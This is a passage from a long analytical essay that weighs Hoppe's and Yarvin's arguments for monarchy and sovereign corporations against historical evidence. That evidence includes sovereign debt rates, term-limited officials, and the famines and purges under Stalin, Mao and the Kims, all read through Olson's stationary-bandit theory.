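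The evidence from successful autocracies is also limited, because there are few of them and Besley and Kudamatsu identified them by their results. Prosperity may have made leadership changes safer, since a rich party can afford to pension off an old leader and reassure his friends. It is therefore uncertain how much of the success came from replacing leaders.

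## Whether hereditary monarchs look further ahead than elected officials

A royal family, like a ruling party, allows a group of rulers to outlast its leader, and it is a much older arrangement. Olson thought a king who valued his dynasty would plan further ahead, and two later writers turned that idea into a general case against democracy.

### The king as owner

The libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe compared a hereditary king to the owner of an estate and an elected official to its caretaker in *The Political Economy of Monarchy and Democracy* (1995), and developed the argument in his 2001 book, *Democracy: The God That Failed*. A king can sell or rent out parts of his realm, keep the proceeds and leave the rest to his heir, so he owns its capital value, which is what all its future revenue is worth today. An elected official controls only the current use of the government's resources,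 and anything he leaves untouched goes to his successor.

In Hoppe's view, an elected ruler is a caretaker who "has no interest in not ruining his country". Suppose a special levy would bring in 10 this year but reduce revenue by 1 in every later year. An elected official with three years left after this one values those losses at less than 3, so he imposes the levy. A king with a discount factor of 0.97, who cares about his heirs' income as much as his own, values them at about 32 and refuses, even if he is eighty.

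Hoppe also argued that people resist a king more than an elected government, a claim that does not depend on kings being more patient. Under a king, one family and its friends live off taxes, and everyone else knows they will never join them, so people resist when the king demands more. In a democracy anyone may win office, so people think of the government as their own and put up with more from it. Hoppe ranked both systems below a society based entirely on private property and did not recommend monarchy.

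For evidence, he mostly compares Europe before and after the First World War. European governments rarely took more than 5% to 8% of national income before the later nineteenth century, but by the mid-1970s they generally spent about half of it. Britain's public debt fell from £900 million in 1815 to under £700 million in 1914, and then rose in peace as well as in war.

The British figures give Hoppe's argument little support. He himself wrote that Britain was the only major European monarchy before 1914 in which an elected parliament held supreme power. The fall in its debt is therefore better evidence for parliaments than for kings. Much of the later spending also paid for services for taxpayers, whereas governments before the twentieth century, he wrote, typically spent more than half their money on the military and almost nothing on welfare.

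### A country with shareholders

An obvious weakness of hereditary rule is that the heir may be a fool. Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, proposed replacing the royal family with shareholders. In *Against political freedom* (2007), published on Unqualified Reservations, the blog he wrote as Mencius Moldbug, he described the state as "a business which owns a country". Investors would hold tradable shares, each with one vote and an equal claim on the profits. They would elect a board to hire and fire the managers, and the residents would be the customers.

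Owning shares in a state may give rulers a more reliable reason to look far ahead than having heirs does. If the state's managers adopt a policy that will reduce profits in twenty years, buyers will pay less for the shares now, so even a shareholder who plans to sell tomorrow has a reason to object, whether or not he cares about his heirs. Yarvin expected a state owned by shareholders to keep its promises, because breaking them would lower the share price and lose people's trust, which would take a long time to regain.

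He gave the example of a state funded by a property tax. If a contract fixes the tax rate, the state can increase its revenue only by making property more valuable, which means making the country a better place to live. But no court could enforce that contract against a sovereign corporation. In the earlier worked example, owners held to a 25% tax would make a profit of 3.5 a year, and residents would keep 21. If the owners could choose their own rate, they would make 6.25, and residents would keep 12.5. The owners would therefore gain by breaking the contract unless the loss of trust cost them more than 2.7 a year.

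The shareholders would also have to control the army. In the comments on Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009), Devin Finbarr objected that one general might attack another to get at the state's revenue. Yarvin replied that "technology obviates loyalty", because weapons could have cryptographic locks that responded only to the shareholders. Anomaly UK's *checked power* (2016) defends parts of the design but concedes that nobody could enforce the shareholders' votes without such locks.

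No country's army works this way. Locked weapons also would not stop managers from paying themselves the profits and recording them as expenses. Shareholders in ordinary companies rely on outside auditors and courts to catch this, and a sovereign corporation would have no court above it.

Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* points out that a chief executive whom a board can dismiss is not a sovereign. This is a good objection to defending an unchecked ruler with the CEO model, but it does little to weaken the model itself, in which managers are supposed to answer to owners. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* accuses Yarvin of mistakenly using the model this way in his writing since 2015, by reassuring people about actual strongmen who meet none of his earlier conditions.

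In a passage quoted by Econlib, Yarvin cited Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong as places that fall well short of his ideal but still serve their residents well. Only Dubai has a hereditary ruler. Singapore's prime ministers hold office through elections, and Hong Kong's British governors usually served for a few years and could not sell or bequeath the colony. They were caretakers in Hoppe's sense, yet Hong Kong grew rich under them. All three places also depend on trade and capital that could move elsewhere, which gives any government a reason to behave well, even if it expects to hold power only briefly.

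### What lenders charged kings

The case for ownership is that owners are more patient than officials, that patient rulers take less, and that their subjects live better as a result. *A Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe’s Thesis on Lesser Harmfulness of Monarchy* objects that a monarch's patience is not enough to show that he violates property rights less. Even if he took less, he could still leave his subjects poor, as the perfectly secure autocrat in McGuire and Olson's model does.

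Interest rates provide some evidence of rulers' patience, because lenders charge more when they fear that a ruler will spend the money and not repay it. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, compared rates on the long-term debt of 31 European states between 1250 and 1750. Some were ruled by kings or princes, and others were self-governing cities whose councillors did not own them. On average, the cities paid about 2 percentage points less. They had also begun to borrow long-term in the thirteenth century, when probably nobody would lend to a king on those terms.

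| Borrower | Period | Approximate interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edward III of England (short-term loans) | 1328–32 | 26% |
| Castile | Early 1500s | Nearly 10% |
| France | 1522 | 8.3% |
| Castile | 1598 | Over 6% |
| Genoa | 1598 | 3% |
| Dutch Republic | Early 1600s | 3% |

Hoppe treated falling interest rates as a sign that people were becoming more farsighted, and he noted that the lowest European rates had dropped to 3% by the seventeenth century. But the Dutch Republic, which Hoppe listed among the exceptions to monarchy, was paying 3% early in that century. Stasavage found that returns on land fell over five centuries and that interest on government debt fell with them. The long decline is therefore weak evidence about whether kings or councils were more patient.

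Wealth alone does not explain the cities' advantage. In the Books and Ideas interview *Small States Big Credit*, Stasavage explained that kings ruled over rich cities too, and that some city-states kept borrowing cheaply after their economies had stagnated. The cities' revenues were also no steadier than those of kings.

A better explanation is that the people who lent to a city often governed it. A city's interest rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower when merchants held more than half the seats on its council. After a revolt in Genoa in 1339, one of the new government's first acts was to burn the official list of its creditors. Stasavage (2007), in *Cities, Constitutions, and Sovereign Borrowing in Europe, 1274–1785*, had already found strong evidence that city-states and merchant power mattered, but less evidence that constitutional limits made any kind of state a safer borrower.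 Chilosi, in *Risky institutions*, similarly found that political regimes strongly affected borrowing costs in early modern Italy, although the fragmentation of legal authority mattered most.

Cheap credit therefore shows that merchant councils kept their promises to merchants. The councils raised much of the money to repay them through taxes on goods, which fell heavily on people who had lent nothing. A council could be reliable towards its creditors and still treat poorer residents harshly.

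Lenders would charge even a patient king high rates if they could not hold him to his word, so the high rates that kings paid are not direct evidence of impatience either. A king's willingness to pay those rates is better evidence. If he borrows at 26% and intends to repay, he values a pound today at least as much as £1.26 next year, so his discount factor is at most 0.79. He may have good reason to borrow at that rate if he would otherwise lose a war and his throne. But if kings were often in that position, they were not planning like the secure owner in Hoppe's argument.

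### Philip II

Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, although he had everything that Hoppe thought would make a ruler patient. He inherited his throne, held it from 1556 to 1598 and left it to his son.

Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, reconstructed the accounts of Castile, Philip's main kingdom, and concluded that he could afford his debts. His revenue exceeded his spending, not counting payments on debt, in all but three years of his reign. Between 1566 and 1596 this surplus averaged nearly a third of revenue, compared with about a fifth in eighteenth-century Britain. Philip defaulted only on short-term loans, when wars became more expensive or less silver arrived from America. After the 1575 default his bankers recovered 62% of what he owed them, and after the 1596 default they recovered 80%.

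Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Serial Defaults, Serial Profits*, found that lending to Philip was profitable overall because bankers earned enough in normal years to cover their losses. In an earlier version of the first paper, Voth and Drelichman described his debt as manageable up to the 1580s, followed by a lasting deterioration. In the published article, they call that deterioration mild.

This is a good defence of Philip as a borrower, but it does not show that he treated his subjects with restraint. He was at war for almost his whole reign, and the Armada he sent against England in 1588 cost two years' revenue to build. In 1576, the year after his third default, his own mutinous soldiers sacked Antwerp, a city that had remained loyal to him.

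Drelichman and Voth argued that the Armada made financial sense when Philip planned it. They estimated that if it had led to victory in the Low Countries, he would have ended his reign with debts of about 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. If they are right, the Armada was the kind of long-term investment Hoppe would expect an owner to make. But a patient king can invest in conquering other countries as well as in improving his own, and his subjects pay for the attempts that fail.

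Philip also had less freedom than Hoppe's owner. The Cortes, Castile's assembly, had to approve the taxes that supplied 43% of his revenue. When he asked it to triple the sales taxes in 1574, it delayed and eventually agreed to double them. He could generally sell long-term bonds only against taxes that the Cortes had approved, and he never defaulted on those bonds. He did default on his short-term loans, which he backed with silver that the Cortes did not control. The Cortes may deserve some credit for the difference, although the bonds were also safer because specific tax revenue backed each one.

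### Coins and wars

A king who reduces the silver in his coins can spend more at once, but he later collects his taxes in the same coins. Between 1544 and his death in 1547, Henry VIII of England cut the silver content of his coinage from about 92% to a third, mainly to pay for wars with France and Scotland. He also sold much of the land he had taken from the monasteries. Henry had married repeatedly in the hope of a son, but after he had one, he still spent a large part of what the boy would have inherited.

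Henry is only one king, but lenders saw debasement as a more general danger. Philip II's short-term loan contracts usually included protection against it.

Hoppe could answer that modern governments have reduced the value of money far more than kings did. In the United States, consumer prices more than tripled between 1971 and 1991. But he also wrote that kings had tried hard to establish paper currencies and failed, which suggests that they inflated less because they lacked the means, not because they were more patient. They may have taxed less for the same reason, since few kings had enough officials to collect a modern income tax.

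Yarvin claimed that kings fought more limited wars, and he found it hard to imagine the First World War happening if the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs had still ruled. But all three families were on their thrones in 1914, and Habsburg Austria-Hungary and Hohenzollern Germany were the first to declare war. One could reply that these emperors already shared power with parliaments and had to consider nationalist opinion. But they still chose the ministers who took their countries to war, and all three dynasties had lost their thrones by the end of 1918.

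### Officials who cannot run again

Hoppe was right that officials behave worse when they have no future in office. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive four-year terms, so second-term mayors cannot run for re-election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of local governments to compare first-term and second-term mayors, and found that first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less. Because mayors who win twice may differ from those who win once, they also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election.

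American states provide similar evidence, because some limit their governors' terms. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending rose when a governor could not run again, but only under Democrats. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) compared governors who had served equally long but faced different limits, to separate the effect of being unable to run again from that of experience. Economic growth was higher under governors who could run again, while taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower.

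These studies support Hoppe's view that a longer future in office can make a ruler more careful. But they also show that elected officials can have a reason for restraint without owning their office. A mayor who wants another term holds back because voters can dismiss him. If he could keep his office for life and leave it to his daughter, he would have a much longer horizon but would no longer have to worry about voters. The Brazilian result therefore gives no reason to expect him to steal less.

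### What a known heir changes

Hereditary succession may make a king care about what happens after his death. People also know in advance who will rule next, which can be useful even if the king detests his heir.

In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states practised primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, while others elected their kings or passed the throne to a brother. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs were much less likely to be overthrown under primogeniture.

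They explained this by the incentives of the people around the king. If his supporters know who will succeed him, they have less need to join a plot to be on the winning side when he dies. An eldest son is also usually young enough to wait, while a brother of about the king's age may die first and so has more reason to seize the throne. Yarvin similarly argued that coups were rare in European monarchies because a king, unlike a dictator, owes his position to a law that everyone can follow.

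Whether a king imposes the levy that brings in 10 now and costs 1 a year afterwards can depend on his son's chance of inheriting as well as on how much he cares about his son. If the king has a 10% chance of dying each year, no rival can overthrow him, and he cares about his son's income as much as his own, he values the later losses at 32 and refuses the levy. If the 10% is instead his yearly chance of being overthrown, he values those losses at only about 7 and imposes the levy, however much he loves his son, because a usurper is unlikely to let the boy inherit.

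A king's concern for his heir makes him plan further ahead only if the throne is likely to pass to that heir. Some of the good government credited to a dynasty's patience may instead come from everyone knowing who will rule next, and a constitution or a ruling party can settle the succession without a royal family. To separate the effect of caring about an heir from the effect of a settled succession, we would have to compare kings whose sons were next in line with equally secure kings whose recognised heirs were distant relatives they cared little about.

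### Did their subjects prosper?

In *Princes and Merchants* (1993), Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer compared the economies of western European regions between 1000 and 1800 by the growth of their cities, because nobody kept national income statistics then. A region under an absolutist prince gained about 100,000 fewer city dwellers per century than a region without one. De Long and Shleifer thought higher taxes might explain this, since an absolutist prince tries to maximise revenue, while other governments care more about general prosperity.

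This fits McGuire and Olson's model better than Hoppe's argument. However, most people lived in the countryside, and city populations are a poor guide to how well peasants lived. Merchants could also move away from a prince who taxed them heavily, so part of the difference may reflect where trade took place rather than how much there was.

In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol studied leaders between 1874 and 2004 and found faster economic growth under hereditary ones, but only in countries that placed weak limits on their leaders. This result is more favourable to dynasties than De Long and Shleifer's, but the two studies make different comparisons. De Long and Shleifer compared absolutist princes with governments that had to share power, while Besley and Reynal-Querol's result compares hereditary rulers with other rulers who also faced few limits. An unchecked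 king may therefore be better for growth than an unchecked general, and a government with effective limits may do as well without a dynasty.

Besley and Reynal-Querol also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when growth was poor. They compared hereditary rule to an informal contract, in which a family keeps power as long as it governs well enough. This differs from ownership, since the owner of a house can neglect it and still leave it to his son.

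Heredity also leaves the ruler's ability to chance. In *History's Masters*, Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. States did better under abler rulers, but a king may have been judged able because his reign went well. Royal families often married relatives, so Ottinger and Voigtländer also compared rulers by how closely related their parents were. The closer the relation, the less able the ruler tended to be and the worse his state performed. Where a parliament limited the monarch's power, his ability made no difference.

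Charles II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was the son of an uncle and his niece, and his family had intermarried for generations. He was often ill and had no children, and his death led to a European war over who would inherit his empire. Royal families married relatives partly to keep their lands together, so in this case concern for the family's estate helped produce an heir who could not manage it. Ottinger and Voigtländer's measure of performance includes gains and losses of territory, which may matter more to a king than to his subjects.

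### The monarchies that are left

Carl Henrik Knutsen and Hanne Fjelde (2013) attributed the relatively secure property in monarchies to longer horizons, based on a comparison of kings with generals and party leaders in modern dictatorships. But the kings who remain in power are an unusual group. Revolutions and coups removed the monarchs of Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Ethiopia and Iran between 1952 and 1979, so data that begin in the 1980s leave them out.

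Looking only at surviving monarchies can make monarchy seem better than it was, because families that governed badly were probably more likely to lose their thrones, just as less skilled dictators drop out of the figures on long-serving rulers. Military dictatorships are not selected in the same way, because new ones keep appearing. Several of the surviving royal families, including those of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, also have large oil or gas revenues, so they have less need to take their subjects' property. The monarchs of Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands kept their thrones after giving up their power, so the good government of those countries is not evidence for hereditary rule.

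Survival is not a reliable sign of good government among republics either. Hoppe described nearly all the older republics as short-lived, but Venice governed itself for about a thousand years before Napoleon conquered it in 1797. Larger states did eventually absorb most self-governing cities, and the usual explanation is that the cities could not compete in war. Stasavage questioned this in a passage that the economist Chris Blattman quoted, because the cities had long been able to borrow for their wars more cheaply than kings.

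In *Was Weber Right?* (2014), Stasavage found that newly self-governing cities grew faster than cities under princes, but that older self-governing cities grew more slowly. He suggested that the merchants and guilds who controlled the older cities had used their power to keep out competitors. The councils of these cities had a long record of repaying their lenders, but they still held back the people they governed.

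## Secure rulers who killed or starved their subjects, and some who did not

Joseph Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for about 24 years, and Mao Zedong ruled China for 27. Both died in office, and millions of the peasants who grew the state's grain starved under each. If a long hold on a territory gives a ruler good reason to keep its people alive and working, something outweighed that reason in both countries.

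In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Olson treats a ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, while Stalin and Mao "may have been maximizing personal power" or something more peculiar. He also thought that a ruler with so much at stake might resist reform more fiercely, for fear that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

Olson disagreed about Stalin. In *Power and Prosperity*, he described him as an unusually clever tax collector.

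### Olson's Stalin

Stalin's government owned nearly all industry, so it could spend the profits as he wished. Olson asked why people still worked hard for a state that took so much of what they made. David Woodruff (2001) explained Olson's answer in a review of the book. Wages were low and necessities expensive, so workers who produced only the normal amount kept barely enough to live on. But the state paid by the piece and let workers keep a larger share of anything extra they produced.

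Suppose a worker normally makes 10 units a day and needs 4 to live. Under a flat tax of 50%, he keeps 5 units, plus half of each extra unit he makes. If the state takes 60% of the first 10 units and 40% of the rest, he keeps 4 of the first 10 and 60% of each extra unit. If this leads him to make 14 units, the state collects 7.6 instead of 5.

According to Olson, quoted in the Mises Review's *New Light on Socialism* (2000), the state paid able people a basic wage close to an unskilled worker's, so it kept most of the value of their ability, but it taxed bonuses lightly to give them a reason to use that ability. Robert Higgs, another reviewer, writes that farm cooperatives owed the state fixed quotas, and families could spend their remaining effort on tiny plots of their own. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is now online* explains that Olson thought confiscating people's wealth also made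 them more willing to work, because it left them poorer.

Stalin's system came close to the fixed charge in the earlier worked example, which left subjects with nothing. Olson's theory implies that subjects may do worse under a ruler who is better at collecting taxes, so the poverty of Soviet workers is consistent with it.

Woodruff found this part of the book convincing, though hardly new to people who had studied Soviet wages. Higgs denied that the planned economies had ever succeeded, and thought the Soviet Union had maintained a formidable army by giving up almost everything else. This objection is weaker if an army was what the ruler wanted. Anderson (2002), in *Review of Power and Prosperity, by Mancur Olson*, objected that Olson gave Stalin too much credit, because much of the capital behind Soviet growth came from the West.

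### Collectivisation and the famine of 1932–33

From 1929 Stalin's government forced peasants to hand over their land and animals to collective farms, which made their grain much easier to take. State grain collections rose from about 11 million tonnes in 1928 to nearly 23 million in 1931, although the harvest had not grown. The government exported part of this grain to pay for machinery. Stalin wrote to his deputy Molotov, "Force grain exports; credits will come" (letter printed in Gregory 2004, *The Political Economy of Stalinism*).

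Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than surrender them, and by 1933 the country had only about half as many horses and cattle as in 1928. The harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor, but the state kept collecting grain. Estimates of the death toll range from about 5.5 million to 8.7 million, mostly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

A patient ruler who cared only about revenue would have had good reason to prevent most of these deaths. Suppose a peasant normally delivers 2 sacks of grain a year, and the state must give up 6 sacks to leave him enough to survive a bad year. A ruler who is sure of keeping power and has a discount factor of 0.97 values the peasant's future deliveries at about 65 sacks, so he gains by keeping the peasant alive. With a 10% yearly risk of overthrow, he values them at about 14 sacks and still gains. Letting the peasant starve benefits the ruler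 only if the ruler's chance of keeping power each year is below about 77%, or, for a fully secure ruler, if the peasant normally delivers less than about a fifth of a sack a year.

At the time, the villages also largely lacked the incentives Olson admired. Officials often collected one quota and then came back for more, so a farm that grew more grain also lost more. The government introduced fixed deliveries per hectare in January 1933, a few months before deaths peaked.

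Revenue alone cannot explain who died, either. *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2021) found that death rates were higher where more of the population was ethnically Ukrainian, even between districts of the same province. A ruler who wanted only revenue would have no reason to treat a Ukrainian village worse than a Russian one with the same harvest. Stalin had a political reason. He wrote in August 1932 that the Soviet Union might lose Ukraine. In January 1933 he and Molotov ordered officials to stop peasants leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus in search of food.

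Some people defend the harm Stalin's policies did as necessary for industrialisation. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) estimated the size of that harm in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* They used a growth model with two sectors, farming and everything else, to measure the obstacles that kept workers and capital out of their most productive uses before 1914. They then projected the tsarist economy forward with the same obstacles and compared the result with what happened under Stalin.

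They estimate that Stalin's policies made people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, but better off by 16% afterwards. A typical person born in 1928 lost about 1% over a lifetime. These figures leave out famine deaths and repression. They also depend on the comparison with tsarist Russia, where monopolies had held back industry. Russia might have done much better than under either the tsars or Stalin if it had removed those monopolies without collectivising its farms.

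Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes the best counterargument, that the heavy industry Stalin built far inland at Magnitogorsk was invaluable in the Second World War. A ruler who expects an invasion has a selfish reason to build such factories, because he will collect no taxes if he loses.

But these estimates measure gains and losses to Soviet consumers, while Olson's theory is about what the ruler gains. A revenue maximiser might choose a policy that cut consumption by a quarter and doubled the state's grain collections. The deaths of millions of peasants and the loss of half the draught animals are harder to explain this way, because they reduced what Stalin could collect later.

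### How quotas starved the best farming regions

Fixed quotas encourage farmers to grow more, but farmers bear the whole loss when a harvest fails. In China between 1959 and 1961, such quotas contributed to a famine that killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people in the countryside, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

Chinese villages kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, so the deaths depended on how unevenly the food was distributed. During the famine, more people died in regions that produced more food per person, although those regions did not have higher death rates before or after it.

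Meng and colleagues attributed this to how the state collected grain. It took a larger share of the expected harvest from more productive regions and could not adjust these quotas when the actual harvest came in. Suppose two provinces each need 100 units of grain to feed their villagers, and both harvests fall 20% below what officials expected.

| | Fertile province | Poorer province |
|---|---|---|
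| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 160 | 96 |
| Left for villagers | 60 | 76 |

The two provinces have grown 256 units and need only 200, but people go hungry in both, especially in the fertile one. The government could have left every villager enough to eat by collecting a total of 56 units instead of 120. In an earlier version of the study, Meng and colleagues estimated that China's food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive.

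More people died in the places that supplied Mao's government with the most grain. If he had let his least valuable subjects die, the poorest regions should have suffered most, so the deaths look more like the result of a mistake than of a calculated choice.

But rigid quotas and false reports can explain how the famine started better than why it lasted so long. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly and reorganise farming into communes. Mao dismissed him and began a new campaign against people with similar doubts. By official figures, the state took about 40% of the 1959 harvest and more than a third of the much smaller 1960 harvest. It began importing large amounts of grain only in 1961.

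The Great Leap had an economic aim, since Mao wanted China to overtake Britain in steel production. An economic aim is harder to find in the Cultural Revolution, which he launched in 1966 against much of his own party. It closed schools and universities, and the national university entrance examination did not return until 1977.

Olson thought the Cultural Revolution had cleared away interest groups that would otherwise have obstructed Deng Xiaoping's later reforms. Woodruff replied that China should then have had less inflation and wasteful investment afterwards than the Soviet Union under Brezhnev, but it had more. Even if Olson was right about the effect, an accidental benefit to Mao's successor doesn't show that Mao was pursuing revenue.

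### Why a ruler might kill people he knows are innocent

In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's secret police arrested about a million and a half people and shot about 680,000 of them. Many had been useful to him, including factory managers, engineers and much of the army's high command. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argued that a rational ruler with poor information about who his enemies are may knowingly kill innocent people to remove enough of the guilty.

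In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of the argument, the dictator acts when the share of enemies in the population passes the level at which he expects to be overthrown. As a simplified example of why his information matters so much, suppose he has 10,000 officials, 1,000 of whom are secretly enemies, and he expects to be overthrown unless he cuts their share to 5%.

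| Share of those arrested who really are enemies | Arrests needed | Innocent people arrested |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 530 | 0 |
| 50% | about 1,110 | about 555 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 15% | 5,000 | 4,250 |

The number of innocent victims rises very quickly as the police get worse at identifying enemies, because each wrongful arrest removes a loyal official and so raises the share of enemies among those who remain. If the police arrested people at random, 10% of those arrested would be enemies, and the ruler could never reach his target.

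Stalin's methods probably made his information worse, because secret police officers who had to reach a set number of arrests had little reason to check whether a suspect was guilty. VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns* explains that the government judged the secret police by whether they fulfilled numerical "limits", much as it judged factory managers by their output. In July 1937 the government set limits for each region, totaling about 269,000 arrests, and regional officials then asked permission to exceed them.

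The model convincingly explains why so many victims were innocent. It explains less well why the Terror was so large, because nobody can observe how many enemies Stalin thought he had or what share of them he thought he could survive. With suitable guesses about both, the model could fit almost any number of deaths.

The timing also fits poorly with the explanation that Stalin killed because he was in danger. In 1932 he wanted to execute Martemyan Riutin, a party member who had distributed a pamphlet calling for Stalin's overthrow, but his closest colleagues did not support the execution. By the mid-1930s, Gregory writes, they were calling him the "master of the house". The mass killing came when they were least able to refuse him. By most outward signs he was safer than he had been five years earlier, though he may still have felt threatened, especially with war approaching.

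### A dynasty with a poor population

Power in North Korea has passed from father to son, which should make its rulers look far ahead. Kim Il Sung led the country from 1948 until his death in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il, publicly recognised as his heir since 1980, succeeded him, and Kim Jong Un succeeded Kim Jong Il in 2011. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person in 2022 was about thirty times as high in South Korea as in the North.

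In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimated that between 600,000 and a million people, or 3% to 5% of the population, died in the famine of the 1990s. The country had lost cheap Soviet supplies, and floods had damaged its crops. But Haggard and Noland found that the government bought less food abroad as foreign aid arrived, so the aid freed money for other uses. The north-east, where many factories had stopped working, suffered especially badly. This is what we would expect from a ruler indifferent to people who produce little for him.

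The North Korean government later acted against people who were producing something. After the famine, many North Koreans had begun to make a living by trading in private markets. In November 2009 the government replaced the currency and at first let each household exchange only 100,000 old won, worth perhaps $40 on the black market. Many traders lost most of their savings.

The family may not have wanted a class of people who could support themselves without the state. This seems more likely than the explanation Olson's defenders could offer, that Kim Jong Il had a short time horizon after his stroke the year before, because his son was about to inherit the same subjects.

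The Kims have an unusual reason to fear prosperity, because South Korea is much richer, shares the North's language and claims its territory. If North Koreans could trade and travel freely, many would want to join the South. East Germany was in a similar position, and it became part of West Germany less than a year after opening its border in 1989. The Chinese and Vietnamese communist parties faced a smaller risk and have remained in power despite decades of market reform. A long horizon may give the Kims a reason to keep the country poor, as it did for the ruler in the earlier example who refused the railway.

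### Lee's Singapore and Deng's China

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person, not adjusted for inflation, rose from about $500 in 1965 to almost $12,000 in 1990, and by then most people lived in flats built by the government.

Lee's government took a great deal from its citizens. A 1966 law let it force owners to sell their land, often below the market price, and by 1985 it owned about three-quarters of the country's land. It also forced people to save. In 1984, workers and their employers together had to pay the equivalent of half of each worker's wage into a state fund. But the savings stayed in the worker's own account and he could use them to buy his flat, so he had something to lose. Stalin's government, by contrast, confiscated people's savings to make them work.

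Lee's government detained some of his opponents for years without trial, but he still had to win elections. Singapore had no oil or farmland to live on, so it needed skilled workers and foreign firms, and the firms could easily have gone elsewhere. Lee is a good example of a ruler who stayed in power for a long time and served his subjects well, but he was not free to do as he liked.

Deng Xiaoping became China's dominant leader at the end of 1978. His government let farming households take over plots of collective land and keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota owed to the state. It also raised the price it paid for quota grain by 20% and paid 50% more than that for grain delivered above the quota. The grain harvest grew from about 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984, and rural incomes more than doubled.

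Deng's farm reform used the same incentive Olson found in Stalin's system, a fixed obligation with a low tax on anything extra. But Deng let farmers keep much of the gain, whereas a ruler maximizing revenue would have raised the quotas until they had little more than they needed to survive. Lee's taxes were also low by international standards. Both men therefore treated their subjects better than McGuire and Olson's secure autocrat would.

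Deng's time horizon doesn't explain the difference between him and Mao either. He was 74 when the reforms began, ten years older than Mao had been at the start of the Great Leap, and he had to bargain with other senior party leaders. If personal security produced good government, Mao should have governed better. Deng may have been planning for the party's future, but many officials had suffered under Mao and also had reason to prevent another leader from gaining so much power. The party's concern for its own survival did not always protect citizens. In June 1989 Deng sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

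Stalin, Mao, the Kims, Lee and Deng are famous because their results were extreme, so we can't use them, or the story of Feng, to estimate how often secure rulers govern well or badly. For that, we would need a list of rulers who looked secure when they took power, drawn up before anyone knew how their subjects would fare.

### Which failures the theory can explain

Olson's theory can explain a ruler's indifference most easily, since it predicts that famine deaths will be concentrated among people who produce little. This seems partly true of North Korea. It is false of Mao's famine, in which the more productive regions suffered more, so evidence can refute an explanation based on indifference.

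The theory can also allow for false information. A ruler who believes his granaries are full may starve his best taxpayers by mistake, but he should change course when he learns the truth. A supporter of the theory therefore has to say when the ruler found out and how quickly he acted. Mao received a serious warning in the summer of 1959 but kept taking large amounts of grain for more than a year.

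Fear of overthrow is a harder explanation to test. Olson always said that insecure rulers would behave badly, and Sonin (2026) surveys a large body of research that explains purges, censorship and repression as attempts to stay in power. But if we call a ruler insecure only because he killed many people, no massacre could count against the theory. We need evidence of insecurity that is separate from the killing, such as coup attempts, hostile armies or colleagues who can outvote him. By those signs, the Kims had a strong reason to fear opening their country, while Stalin's domestic rivals were weaker in 1937 than in 1932.

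This still leaves Cowen's objection that some rulers want things other than revenue. Gregory tried to test it by comparing a stationary bandit with a "selfish dictator", who will sacrifice economic results for political power. He admitted that the two often act alike, since either would put his most trusted allies in charge of important industries. An Independent Institute review of his book reports that Gregory found Stalin's decisions served political aims and ideology more than economic rationality. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, surveyed evidence that Stalin did want to accumulate capital, within limits he could not always control. Both descriptions could be true if Stalin wanted factories partly for the power they gave him.

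Some of a ruler's other goals fit the theory because he needs revenue to achieve them. A ruler who wants tanks, palaces or steelworks has the same reason to keep taxpayers productive as one who simply wants money. The theory fails when a ruler pursues a goal even though doing so destroys his revenue. Pol Pot emptied Cambodia's cities and abolished money after taking power in 1975, and at least a million and a half people died in less than four years. He and Mao may well have valued revolution as kings valued palaces. But if the theory allows a ruler to value a goal enough to sacrifice his revenue for it, it no longer gives his subjects a reason to expect that he will keep them alive.

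## Whether a ruler's self-interest extends to free inquiry and dissent

A ruler who lives on taxes might have selfish reasons to tolerate free inquiry or dissent, though Olson did not claim that a secure autocrat would.

### What he gains and what he risks

New seeds, medicines and machines raise output, and people develop more of them when they can question accepted ideas and read each other's work. A ruler who collects half of any extra income therefore has a reason to let scientists work freely. Critics can also tell him what his officials would rather hide. A newspaper that exposes a governor's thefts helps the ruler as well as the governor's victims, since the ruler could have taxed the stolen money. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press is the best early warning of famine, and China under Mao had no free press during the famine in 1959.

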